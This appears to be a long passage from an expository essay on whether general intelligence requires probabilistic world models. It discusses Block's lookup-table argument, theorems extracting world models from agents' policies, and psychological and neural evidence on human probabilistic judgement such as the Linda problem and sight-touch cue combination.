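His target was the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. Block first improved the idea behind the test, so that intelligence became the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a person might say. He then argued against this definition:

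1. If the definition is right, every system with this capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine could have the capacity simply by looking up its replies in a table.
3. That machine would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore, the definition is wrong, and behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent.

To build the machine, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into a fixed time, say an hour. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that message and prints the next line. After the judge's second message, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up. Block thought any intelligence in the replies belonged to the programmers.

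He concluded only that some inner workings don't amount to intelligence, not that there is one right kind. Someone who thinks intelligence requires explicit inference could therefore use his argument to deny that as-if inference is enough, but the argument gives no reason to think that intelligent systems calculate with probabilities.

Legg and Hutter reject the third premise, since they accept that an enormous table would count as intelligent. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares it to a man who courts someone by reciting love poetry that a friend whispers to him. But the comparison seems to favour Block, because a poet could have spoken the same words, and the difference lies in how the man came to say them.

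The lookup-table example is also complicated by the question of who or what writes the table. Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), argues that the table must be exhaustive, without relying on vaguely imagined tricks, and that no sentient beings may create it by acting out responses to every possible input. Otherwise, the machine would only play back thinking that those beings had already done. But something must still produce the sensible replies, and a program that could do that might itself be intelligent.

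### How large the table would be

Suppose the judge has ten sensible choices for each word of a message, which is a low estimate. A ten-word message can then take 10<sup>10</sup> forms. The machine needs a separate entry for every sequence of the judge's messages, with only one reply in each entry. Five messages require about 10<sup>50</sup> entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Eight require about 10<sup>80</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Eight such messages and eight replies of the same length would take about a minute to say aloud.

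The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asked how long a test a memorising machine could pass under the laws of nature. He had earlier based a limit on the age of the universe, and he now showed that communication time sets a shorter one. A machine can't use a reply stored a light year away, because fetching it would take at least two years. Enlarging the store doesn't help much, because doubling its radius multiplies its volume by eight, while one more message multiplies the size of the table by ten billion. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports that a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

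Block answered objections of this kind by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his claim is about what intelligence is, not what anyone can build. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote wouldn't be a genuine note, even if no forger could ever make one. A commenter on *Against strong bayesianism*, the post in which Ngo described his own lookup table, made the same point about Block's argument.

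Block is right that behaving intelligently isn't enough to be intelligent, but Shieber argues that the Turing test can still reveal whether a machine meets the further condition that the test's critics require. If a machine converses sensibly for ten minutes, the judge can be sure that it isn't reading from a complete table, and so that it has some more compact way of producing its replies. Definitions of intelligence that count resources can also exclude the table because of its size. In doing so they accept part of psychologism, since the table's size is a fact about the machine's internal structure.

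So a real agent needs compact structure that generalises to cases it hasn't met. That structure need not be probabilistic. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers would have about 10<sup>40</sup> entries, but a child who knows the 100 sums of single digits and how to carry can work out any of them.

### The good regulator theorem

Several theorems are meant to show what an agent's success implies about its inner structure. The oldest well-known one is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that controls something else, like a thermostat. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it minimises the entropy of the results, a measure of how unpredictable they are.

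The theorem establishes much less than its title suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that such a regulator must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this pairing of states with actions as a model of the system, but the policy could assign the same action to every state.

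For example, suppose a controller can open or shut a greenhouse vent. If the temperature stays at 20 degrees only when the vent is open in hot weather and shut in cold weather, the controller has to respond to the weather, and it makes some sense to say that its policy reflects how the greenhouse works. If better walls kept the temperature at 20 degrees in any weather as long as the vent was shut, a vent that had rusted shut would be a perfect regulator, and its "model" would contain nothing about the weather. A controller that kept the greenhouse at a steady −5 degrees would also minimise entropy, even though the plants would die.

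### Agents that cope with change

The newer theorems start from success at many tasks instead of one. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt consider agents that cope with distributional shifts, which are changes in the probabilities that govern an environment. The spread of the disease at the clinic is one such shift. They assume the agent satisfies a regret bound, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible result, across a large set of these shifts. They prove that it must then have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. For an optimal agent, the model converges to the true one.

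The clinic's biopsies show how decisions can reveal such a model. With the original costs, a biopsy is worthwhile when the odds of illness are above 1 to 20. An observer can ask how common the disease would have to be before the agent started ordering biopsies for patients who test positive. If the answer is a prevalence of about 0.5%, the odds before the test are 1 to 200, so a positive result must raise them tenfold. The observer has then learned that ill women are ten times as likely as healthy women to test positive, without the agent stating it.

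The observer can't work out the two rates from this shift alone, because they could be 90% and 9%, or 50% and 5%. To tell these apart, the observer needs other shifts or decisions, which is why the theorem requires a large set.

### World models and general goals

Richens and colleagues then asked what an agent must know if its environment stays the same but its goals vary. They were responding to an old dispute about whether intelligent behaviour requires internal representations of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model and an agent can constantly interact with it. If he was right, engineers could build general agents without the difficult work of learning a model.

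The term "world model" is confusing because people use it in several ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models of how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators among its uses. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean an estimate, with bounded error, of each transition probability, which is the probability that taking a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state.

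Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in.
- The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and alert them". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
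- For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance that any policy would have.

The last assumption is the one that makes the agent general. It requires competence and doesn't require any of Savage's conditions on preferences. From the policy of such an agent, an observer can calculate an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, and the error satisfies

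$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time. If an agent handles goals of depth 101 with a failure rate *δ* of 0.1, the estimate of this probability from its behaviour is within 7 percentage points of the truth. At a depth of 10,001, it is within 0.7 points. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the estimate at that depth is within about 2 points. An agent with long-range goals must therefore have learned a lot about its environment, even if it often fails.

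### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof of the theorem is a method for finding the probabilities. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens 70% of the time. The observer doesn't know this number and can't look inside the robot. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- press the red button, and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes
- press the blue button, and then have the door open more than *k* times in ten pushes

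The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its best option is to press the button for the more likely alternative. The observer only needs to see this first action, and asks again with different values of *k*.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
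| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The robot switches from blue to red at *k* = 7, which happens only if the door opens on between about 64.5% and 74% of pushes. The method estimates this rate as (7 − 0.5)/10, or 65%. If the goals involve 100 pushes instead of ten, an optimal robot switches at *k* = 70, which narrows the range to between about 69.4% and 70.4%.

A less competent robot's choices give a less precise estimate. If its failure rate is 0.5, it may choose the less likely alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 55% to 75%.

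The goal "at most seven openings in ten pushes" is complicated in this formal language because it has to list 968 sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, instead uses goals with only two alternatives. The observer asks the robot to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures. The chance of three openings in a row is 34%, of four is 24%, and of a single failure is 30%. The robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the chance of an opening on each push is between 68.2% and 72.5%. If the robot also prefers 33 openings to ten failures, but ten failures to 34 openings, the range narrows to between 69.7% and 70.1%.

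Richens and colleagues tested a method of this kind on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents, but the method still worked well on average.

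The experiment provides little evidence about Brooks's view, however, because it didn't test agents that learned to act without building a model. Each agent had learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The result shows that observers can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

### Exceptions to the theorem

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step need not know any transition probability. A robot that has one push to open one of two doors only has to know which door opens more often. It would make the same choice whether the doors opened 70% and 60% of the time or 7% and 6%. If all actions are equally likely to succeed, any choice is optimal, so the choice is no evidence of what the robot knows. Most of what people would call general intelligence involves more than one step, so this exception doesn't cover it.

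The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a capable agent knows the probability of a rare event, such as an unusual accident. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1%, even a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 may have a model that is wrong by more than 0.4 percentage points, four times the probability itself.

An agent can know the transition probabilities without knowing all the causes. Suppose a fever and a rash tend to appear together the day after an infection. An agent can plan well if it knows how often each combination follows each action. It doesn't need to know whether the fever causes the rash or the rash causes the fever, unless someone introduces a drug that suppresses only the fever. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in the same environment.

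The assumption that the agent always sees the full state of its environment is especially important here because it leaves the agent no hidden facts to infer. The agent needs to predict what its actions will do, but it never has to work out from a test result whether a patient is ill. The probabilities in its world model are like the test's error rates, which are inputs to Bayes' rule. The theorem doesn't show that the agent ever combines them with a prior to reach a posterior.

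Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that sometimes act at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the buttons by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half of the best success rate while revealing nothing. The extension still doesn't show that an agent must revise its beliefs in the light of evidence. In its proof, the best policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random, whatever it observes, so the agent only has to know which goal is more likely.

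The goals in this extension also refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an agent could satisfy all such goals as well as possible without knowing anything about how the states change. Adding a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, since wandering at random would no longer be the best policy.

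### What it means to contain a model

Suppose a machine, like Block's, consists only of a table that lists "blue" for values of *k* from 0 to 6 and "red" for 7 to 10. The observer would extract the same estimate of 65% from it as from the robot, although no entry in the table is a probability. The method uses only the policy, so it gives the same result for any two systems with the same policy, however they work inside.

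When Richens and colleagues say that general agents contain world models, they mean that the policy fully determines one. They state that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. David Kirsh ties explicitness to how readily a system can use information. By that standard, the list contains the door's probability only in a very weak sense, because the observer has to ask several questions and then do a calculation that the machine can't do.

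This also limits their claim that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Brooks objected to building representations into a robot, and a robot without them could still have a policy from which someone else can work out the transition probabilities. The theorem does rule out an agent becoming general without acquiring that information in some form. If an environment is too complicated for anyone to learn its probabilities, no agent, however well designed, will reliably achieve long-range goals in it.

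The theorem proves more about an agent's inner structure when the agent's resources are limited. A list with eleven entries is enough for ten pushes, but the number of possible goals grows enormously with depth, and an agent with a small memory can't store a choice for each. It needs a compact way to produce the right choices, and for the door this will probably involve something that stands for 70%.

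Even then, it doesn't need to calculate the probability of any goal. A simple robot could store the number 0.7, multiply it by the number of pushes and round to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. It would press blue if *k* is below the result and red otherwise. For every number of pushes from one to ten, this rule chooses the more likely alternative. Because it stores a success rate, the robot comes closer to explicit inference than the list does, but it has no general procedure for combining probabilities and couldn't report how likely it is to succeed.

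### When a system counts as a reasoner

Other researchers ask when an observer can consistently describe a physical system as a reasoner with beliefs. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor proposed a condition in 2021. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) summarises it. The observer assigns a set of beliefs to each internal state of the system. This interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the system's state, the beliefs assigned to the new state are those that Bayes' rule would produce from the old ones.

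In the simplest case, the hidden facts don't change. If *b<sub>m</sub>*(*h*) is the credence in hypothesis *h* that the observer assigns to state *m*, and input *i* moves the system to state *m*′, the condition is

$$b_{m'}(h) = \frac{P(i \mid h)\, b_m(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(i \mid h')\, b_m(h')}$$

The machine that counted the tosses of a bent coin satisfies this condition, because when it adds one to a count, the new pair of counts corresponds to the posterior.

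However, the condition is easy to satisfy, and even a stone meets it. A stone has only one relevant state, so its beliefs can never change. An observer can consistently interpret it as a reasoner who thinks that nothing it experiences is evidence about anything, because Bayes' rule never requires such a reasoner to change its mind.

The list-keeping agent at the clinic, which closes a hundredth of the gap after each diagnosis, is a more serious example. A Bayesian reasoner would eventually settle into exactly this rule if it believed that the true figure was slowly drifting and that each diagnosis measured it with an error that follows a bell curve. The typical drift between diagnoses would have to be about a hundredth of the size of a typical error. So an observer can interpret the agent as performing Bayesian inference about a drifting quantity, although its designer only wanted a simple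 way to keep an average up to date. Under this interpretation, the agent has some odd beliefs, because real diagnoses are either "ill" or "healthy" and don't follow a bell curve.

Virgo and colleagues found that a system with one consistent interpretation always has others. In 2022 Biehl and Virgo extended the approach to systems that also act and pursue goals.

McGregor and colleagues go further and ignore the internal states. In their approach, a theorist who knows a system's complete policy looks for an imaginary environment and a definition of success for which that policy gives the highest chance of succeeding at least once. The environment represents what the system "believes" about its surroundings, and the definition of success represents what it "wants". They prove that every system has such an interpretation, but it can be trivial. If success is impossible in the imaginary environment,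 every policy is equally good, so even a stone can be interpreted as pursuing a goal it cannot reach.

They also found that a policy is the *only* best policy in some environment exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, one can construct an environment in which any departure from it permanently rules out success. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if it is optimal, each of those would do just as well. Checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some set of beliefs and goals is therefore a poor way to identify agents, because Block's table and a clockwork toy would both qualify.

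When this imaginary reasoner learns something new, its beliefs change in an unexpected way. Suppose a sailor on a sinking boat sends a radio message, which gets through 90% of the time, and receives no acknowledgement. If the message got through, help is coming whatever the sailor does next. If it didn't, the radio is broken and only a flare will attract attention. The sailor should therefore fire the flare. An observer who inferred the sailor's beliefs from this action alone might conclude that the sailor was certain the radio had failed, when the sailor should think that only 10% likely.

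McGregor and colleagues prove that a theorist may always update a system's beliefs this way, using Bayes' rule with the added assumption that the system hasn't yet succeeded. They call this "value-laden filtering" because the goal affects the beliefs. The theorist can instead use the ordinary Bayes' rule by describing the goal so that only the first success counts. The sailor then has 90% credence that the message got through, and fires the flare because it is useful only if the message didn't. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the behaviour which credence the sailor has.

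Limits on memory can rule out even these generous interpretations. Suppose a driver must go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look identical and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. Always turning fails at the first junction and always going straight fails at the second, so the best the driver can do is toss a coin each time, which works one time in four. McGregor and colleagues show that for a version of this problem, no choice of beliefs and goals makes the best policy match that of a reasoner who updates by value-laden filtering. The best program for a machine with very little memory may therefore not behave like a consistent probabilistic reasoner.

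McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't determine which of the permitted interpretations is most useful, and they suspect the answer involves bounded rationality. They also don't claim that a system thinks about the beliefs they attribute to it. Explaining its pattern of delays and errors would require an account of how it processes information.

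## Evidence from human judgement and perception

Humans are the usual example of general intelligence, so if general intelligence requires coherent credences, people should have them, at least roughly. Psychologists can test this by varying a problem and seeing how people's answers change, and neuroscientists can record brain activity. The results depend heavily on the task. People often break one of the simplest rules of probability when they judge probabilities from a verbal description, but their estimates of an object's size from sight and touch are close to statistically optimal.

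### The conjunction fallacy

"A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, because A holds in every case where both hold. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule. They tested it with a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer, which breaks the rule.

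They argue that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. In a longer version with eight statements about Linda, the average rankings for probability and resemblance had a correlation of 0.98. When participants were told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Doctoral students in decision science got the longer version wrong about as often as beginners, but training did help when the comparison was easier to see.

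| Version of the Linda problem | People | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |

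If general intelligence required coherent judgement, most of these undergraduates would lack it, which nobody believes. A defender of the requirement could answer that people's statements about probability may not match the credences that guide their actions.

This answer is less convincing for a game that never mentioned probability. Students were shown a die with four green faces and two red ones, and picked a sequence of colours. They won $25 if their sequence appeared on consecutive rolls in a series of 20. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses, but it looks more like the die because more of it is green. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% picked the longer sequence, which cut their chance of winning from about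 12% to 8%. Their incoherence made them less successful at the goal they had been given, but not by enough to make anyone doubt their general intelligence.

### Wording, formats and limited reasoners

Some critics think the students understood the question differently from what the researchers intended. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" beside "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" may take the first to mean that she isn't a feminist, in which case the popular answer breaks no rule. *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies* reviews several explanations of this kind. It also reports Moro's finding that violations remain common even when the list includes "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate statement.

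Tversky and Kahneman had checked for the same misreading among doctors. They asked 103 internists to rank how likely various symptoms were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung or some other condition. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone. They then asked 62 of the internists whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said no.

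Changing the format has a larger effect than clarifying the words. In another problem, students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of them. When a new group estimated how many of 100 men fit each description, the figure fell to 25%, and it fell to 11% in a group that also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Gigerenzer has argued that counts make many such biases disappear. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is sympathetic to this research programme but much less so to the attempt to discredit the original findings. Both sides can be right, since people who answer correctly in one format still make mistakes in another.

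Other studies suggest that the failures are less general than the Linda problem implies. *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* (Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues, 2015) found that people's confidence in related statements was coherent more often than expected by chance, except in the setting known to cause the conjunction fallacy. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found significantly fewer violations among people offered mild incentives. Tversky and Kahneman say they built their problems to elicit errors, so the percentages don't measure how often people are incoherent in daily life.

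Another defence is that full coherence across many beliefs is computationally intractable, so nobody should expect it of a brain. This excuses some of the errors. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of mostly professional forecasters gave a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability of 0.14%, while another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break. No forecaster saw both questions, and nobody can check every more specific event to make sure that none seems more probable. But the students who saw both statements about Linda had only one comparison to make. Limited computation can't explain their error, though it may explain why people have quick habits of judgement that they don't stop to check.

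### Combining sight and touch

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from perception. Ernst and Banks (2002) had four people judge the height of a virtual raised bar, about 55 mm tall, by looking at it and gripping it between finger and thumb. A screen and mirror produced the image, and two motorised devices pushed back against the fingers, so the experimenters could make the bar look taller than it felt without anyone noticing.

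Suppose sight gives an estimate *s*<sub>V</sub> with variance σ<sub>V</sub><sup>2</sup>, and touch gives *s*<sub>H</sub> with variance σ<sub>H</sub><sup>2</sup>, where the variance measures how much an estimate scatters from one look or grip to the next. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and no height is more probable than another beforehand, the most probable height is

$$\hat{s} = w_V s_V + (1 - w_V)\, s_H, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_H^2}$$

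Each sense counts in proportion to its reliability. The combined estimate also has a smaller variance than either sense alone, namely σ<sub>V</sub><sup>2</sup>σ<sub>H</sub><sup>2</sup>/(σ<sub>V</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>H</sub><sup>2</sup>).

Ernst and Banks first measured the smallest difference in height that people could reliably detect with each sense alone. It was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch, 4% for sight with a clear image, and 20% for sight with the noisiest image, in which the experimenters scattered the dots that made up the image. These thresholds are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so sight should get a weight of about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest. A bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall should then seem about 57 mm tall with the clear image and 53 mm with the noisiest.

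People's judgements closely matched these predictions, and combining the senses made the judgements more precise by about the predicted amount. The noise changed at random from trial to trial and participants received no feedback, so they must have adjusted the weights within the one second each bar was present.

This is much better evidence of as-if inference than a curve fitted afterwards, because the measurements of each sense fixed the predictions in advance. It isn't evidence that the brain calculates with variances, since Ernst and Banks describe a possible mechanism that gets the same result without them. In this mechanism, one group of neurons would respond to seen heights and another to felt heights, with each neuron responding most to its preferred height. A clear image would produce a sharp peak of activity in the first group, and a noisy image a broad one. If the brain multiplied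 the two groups' patterns of activity point by point, the peak of the product would lie closer to the sharper of the two peaks. This would be implicit inference, because the shape of the activity carries the information about reliability and the brain needs no separate number for it.

The task is also much narrower than the Linda problem. It involves one quantity, two familiar sources of information and no significant prior, and people have had a lifetime of practice at looking at things while holding them. People could be able to weigh sight against touch and still have poor judgement about nearly everything else.

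### Changing the costs and the priors

A brain that kept priors, likelihoods and costs separate should meet the transfer criterion. In 2003 Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy tested this for costs. Volunteers had to touch a small target on a screen quickly, and lost points if they hit a penalty area that overlapped it. Since fast movements are imprecise, the best strategy is to aim away from the penalty area, and further away when the penalty is larger. The volunteers practised the movement before any penalties applied. Once penalties were introduced, most shifted their aim by nearly the best amount, with no sign of gradual learning.

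So participants could combine what they knew about their own imprecision with penalties they had just learned. They may not have calculated the adjustment, because a simple habit of keeping further from more dangerous things would produce a similar shift. The shift was close to the best amount, which is evidence against a very crude habit but not against a well-tuned one.

Priors seem to change more slowly. People judge whether a shaded disc is a bump or a dent partly by assuming that light comes from above. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch such shapes, whose feel implied that the light came from a different direction. With practice, people's assumed direction shifted, and the shift carried over to a visual task they hadn't practised. A table of responses to particular images wouldn't have produced this transfer, so the visual system seems to store something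 like a prior about light that several tasks share.

This, together with the imperfect transfer that Kiryakova and colleagues found, suggests that human perception has some separable parts but recombines them less freely than the clinic's formula program does.

### Recordings of uncertainty in the brain

Behaviour suggests that people and other animals can gauge their own uncertainty and use it to make decisions. Lippl and colleagues describe experiments in which subjects watch moving dots and choose either to report their direction, which earns a large reward if correct, or to take a smaller, guaranteed reward. Both humans and animals tend to take the guaranteed reward when the dots appear only briefly.

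Finding this uncertainty in the brain is harder than finding a neuron that responds to an edge, because an experimenter can measure an edge in the world, but the uncertainty belongs to the observer. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), a group of neuroscientists and philosophers that includes Ned Block, address this problem in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*.

In 2020 Edgar Walker, R. James Cotton, Wei Ji Ma and Andreas Tolias published a test in which monkeys saw a striped pattern and had to indicate which of two categories it came from. Both categories centred on the same angle, but one had a narrow spread of angles and the other a wide spread. If the typical spreads are 3 and 15 degrees, an observer whose measurements are typically off by 1 degree should choose the narrow category when the measured angle is within about 5.7 degrees of the centre. If the typical error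 is 10 degrees, the limit should be 13.4 degrees, because a pattern from the narrow category will now often look further from the centre than it is. To decide well, the observer therefore has to take into account how uncertain its measurement is, as well as its best guess at the angle.

The researchers recorded groups of neurons in the monkeys' primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They trained a neural network to estimate from each trial's activity how probable that activity would be at every possible angle. A wider curve meant greater uncertainty. A model that used each trial's curve predicted the monkeys' choices better than one that ignored changes in its width, even among trials with the same contrast. So the visual cortex carries information about uncertainty from moment to moment, and the monkeys' choices vary with it. But the researchers'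 network extracted the curve, and a brain could produce similar choices with a simpler signal that rises and falls with the curve's width.

Recordings from macaque visual cortex offer a better candidate for a representation of uncertainty, one that comes close to the source invariance Lippl and colleagues ask for. A neuron's gain, the factor that multiplies its response, varies when the same image appears repeatedly. The gain varied more when orientation was more uncertain, and to roughly the same extent for two different ways of making the image uncertain. However, the recordings don't show whether the animal can use this signal in a new task.

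Similar studies have examined human brain scans and movement. *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity*, a conference abstract, notes that earlier scanning studies focused mainly on spontaneous changes in uncertainty, and tests changes produced by varying an image's contrast. In *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, monkeys first reached for targets at eight evenly spaced positions, then for targets drawn from a prior distribution around a central direction. As the title indicates, uncertainty had lasting effects in this area, which helps prepare movements.

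This evidence does not settle how neurons encode uncertainty. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) proposes that each momentary pattern of neural activity is a sample from a probability distribution. On this theory, each pattern is a single guess about the scene, and only the variation between guesses over time encodes the uncertainty.

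### Sampling instead of calculating

Sampling may explain why people perceive so well but do so badly on the Linda problem. Sanborn and Chater (2016) argue in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* that the brain needn't represent or calculate probabilities. Instead, they argue, it draws samples by recalling examples or imagining situations. The frequencies in these samples would match the probabilities if the brain drew infinitely many, but with only a few samples they are wrong in systematic ways.

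Some errors come from where the sampling starts. According to *Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, a small sample depends on its starting point because the mind hasn't had time to explore other possibilities, and this may explain anchoring, in which the first number someone considers pulls their later estimates towards it. A description can also provide a starting point. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and asked others how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. The typical estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. *The Bayesian Sampler* points out that "ing" gives people a better starting point for finding examples.

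Another error comes from correcting for a small sample. If something happens in both of two imagined cases, it doesn't follow that it always happens. One sensible correction is the coin machine's rule, which gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%. But the rule also raises small probabilities, and the smaller the sample, the more it raises them.

Suppose someone has a coherent mental model in which a woman like Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. If the person imagines 20 women for the first question, the average estimate is (1 + 1)/22, or 9%. If the longer description is harder to work with and the person has time to imagine only five women, the average estimate for the second question is (0.2 + 1)/7, or 17%. About 94% of people who answered this way would break the conjunction rule, even though their mental models obey it. If they imagined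 ten women for each question, only about 22% would break it.

Asking for counts might help because it leads people to use one sample for both questions. If they imagine 100 men, count those who have had heart attacks, and then count how many of those are over 55, the second number can't be larger than the first. This would fit the drop from 65% to 25% in the health survey, although the experiment didn't test what the students imagined.

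The sampling account revives an idea that Tversky and Kahneman had rejected. They quoted the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", and replied that they suspected incoherence goes deeper. Sanborn and Chater think people may have a coherent model after all, but one whose probabilities they can't read off exactly. If errors come from small samples, they should shrink when people have more time or give many separate answers to the same question, whereas if people are judging resemblance, more time should make little difference.

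*Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain* likewise holds that the brain "neither represents nor calculates with probabilities". A brain that samples could still perform explicit inference, though. On Icard's account a tendency to sample is itself a credence, and the clinic's sampler performed explicit inference because its urns were separate. Experiments on transfer are needed to test whether people's mental models have separable parts like those urns, because evidence of sampling alone doesn't show this.

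### What a good fit shows

When a Bayesian model predicts people's answers well, realists and instrumentalists disagree about whether this shows anything about the mechanism.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends realism about the best models of perception. He argues that these models explain people's judgements by describing real states that act as priors, and that the explanation would be much weaker if those states were fictional. The experiment on the assumed direction of light fits his view well, since one change in a prior explains changes in two tasks. Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès defended instrumentalism in 2012, with cue combination as their main example. They argued that even if such models predict behaviour successfully, this isn't enough to show that the brain carries out Bayesian inference. Ernst and Banks's suggestion about multiplying patterns of activity supports this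 argument, because it shows how a brain could behave as the formula predicts without representing its terms.

Critics such as Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, and Matt Jones and Bradley Love, think many of the fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because a modeller can choose the prior, the likelihood and the loss function after seeing the data. For example, if someone had given sight a weight of only 0.6 for a clear bar, a modeller could have saved the theory by supposing that the person overestimates how unreliable sight is. Ernst and Banks were much less free to make such adjustments because they had already measured the reliability of both senses. In the sampling account of the Linda problem, by contrast, the predicted share of people who break the rule can range from 22% to 94%, depending on how many samples the theorist assumes. The criticism applies to this account until someone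 measures the number of samples independently.

In *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, Eberhardt and Danks found a further problem in how researchers test the models. In one study, children heard stories about an animal that developed a symptom every day, and had to pick the cause. The researchers compared the proportion of children who picked each cause with the posterior that a single ideal child would have. But if every child had that posterior and picked the most probable cause, they would all have given the same answer. With posteriors of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for three options, everyone should choose the third, but the usual test counts the model as successful if 30% of participants choose the first, 30% the second and 40% the third.

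One defence of the Bayesian models is that each child reports the first cause that comes to mind, like a sampler that stops at its first match. The distribution of the group's answers would then match the posterior. But anyone who accepts this defence must give up the claim that individuals choose as an ideal reasoner would, and Eberhardt and Danks conclude that confirming the models would require a new account of rationality.

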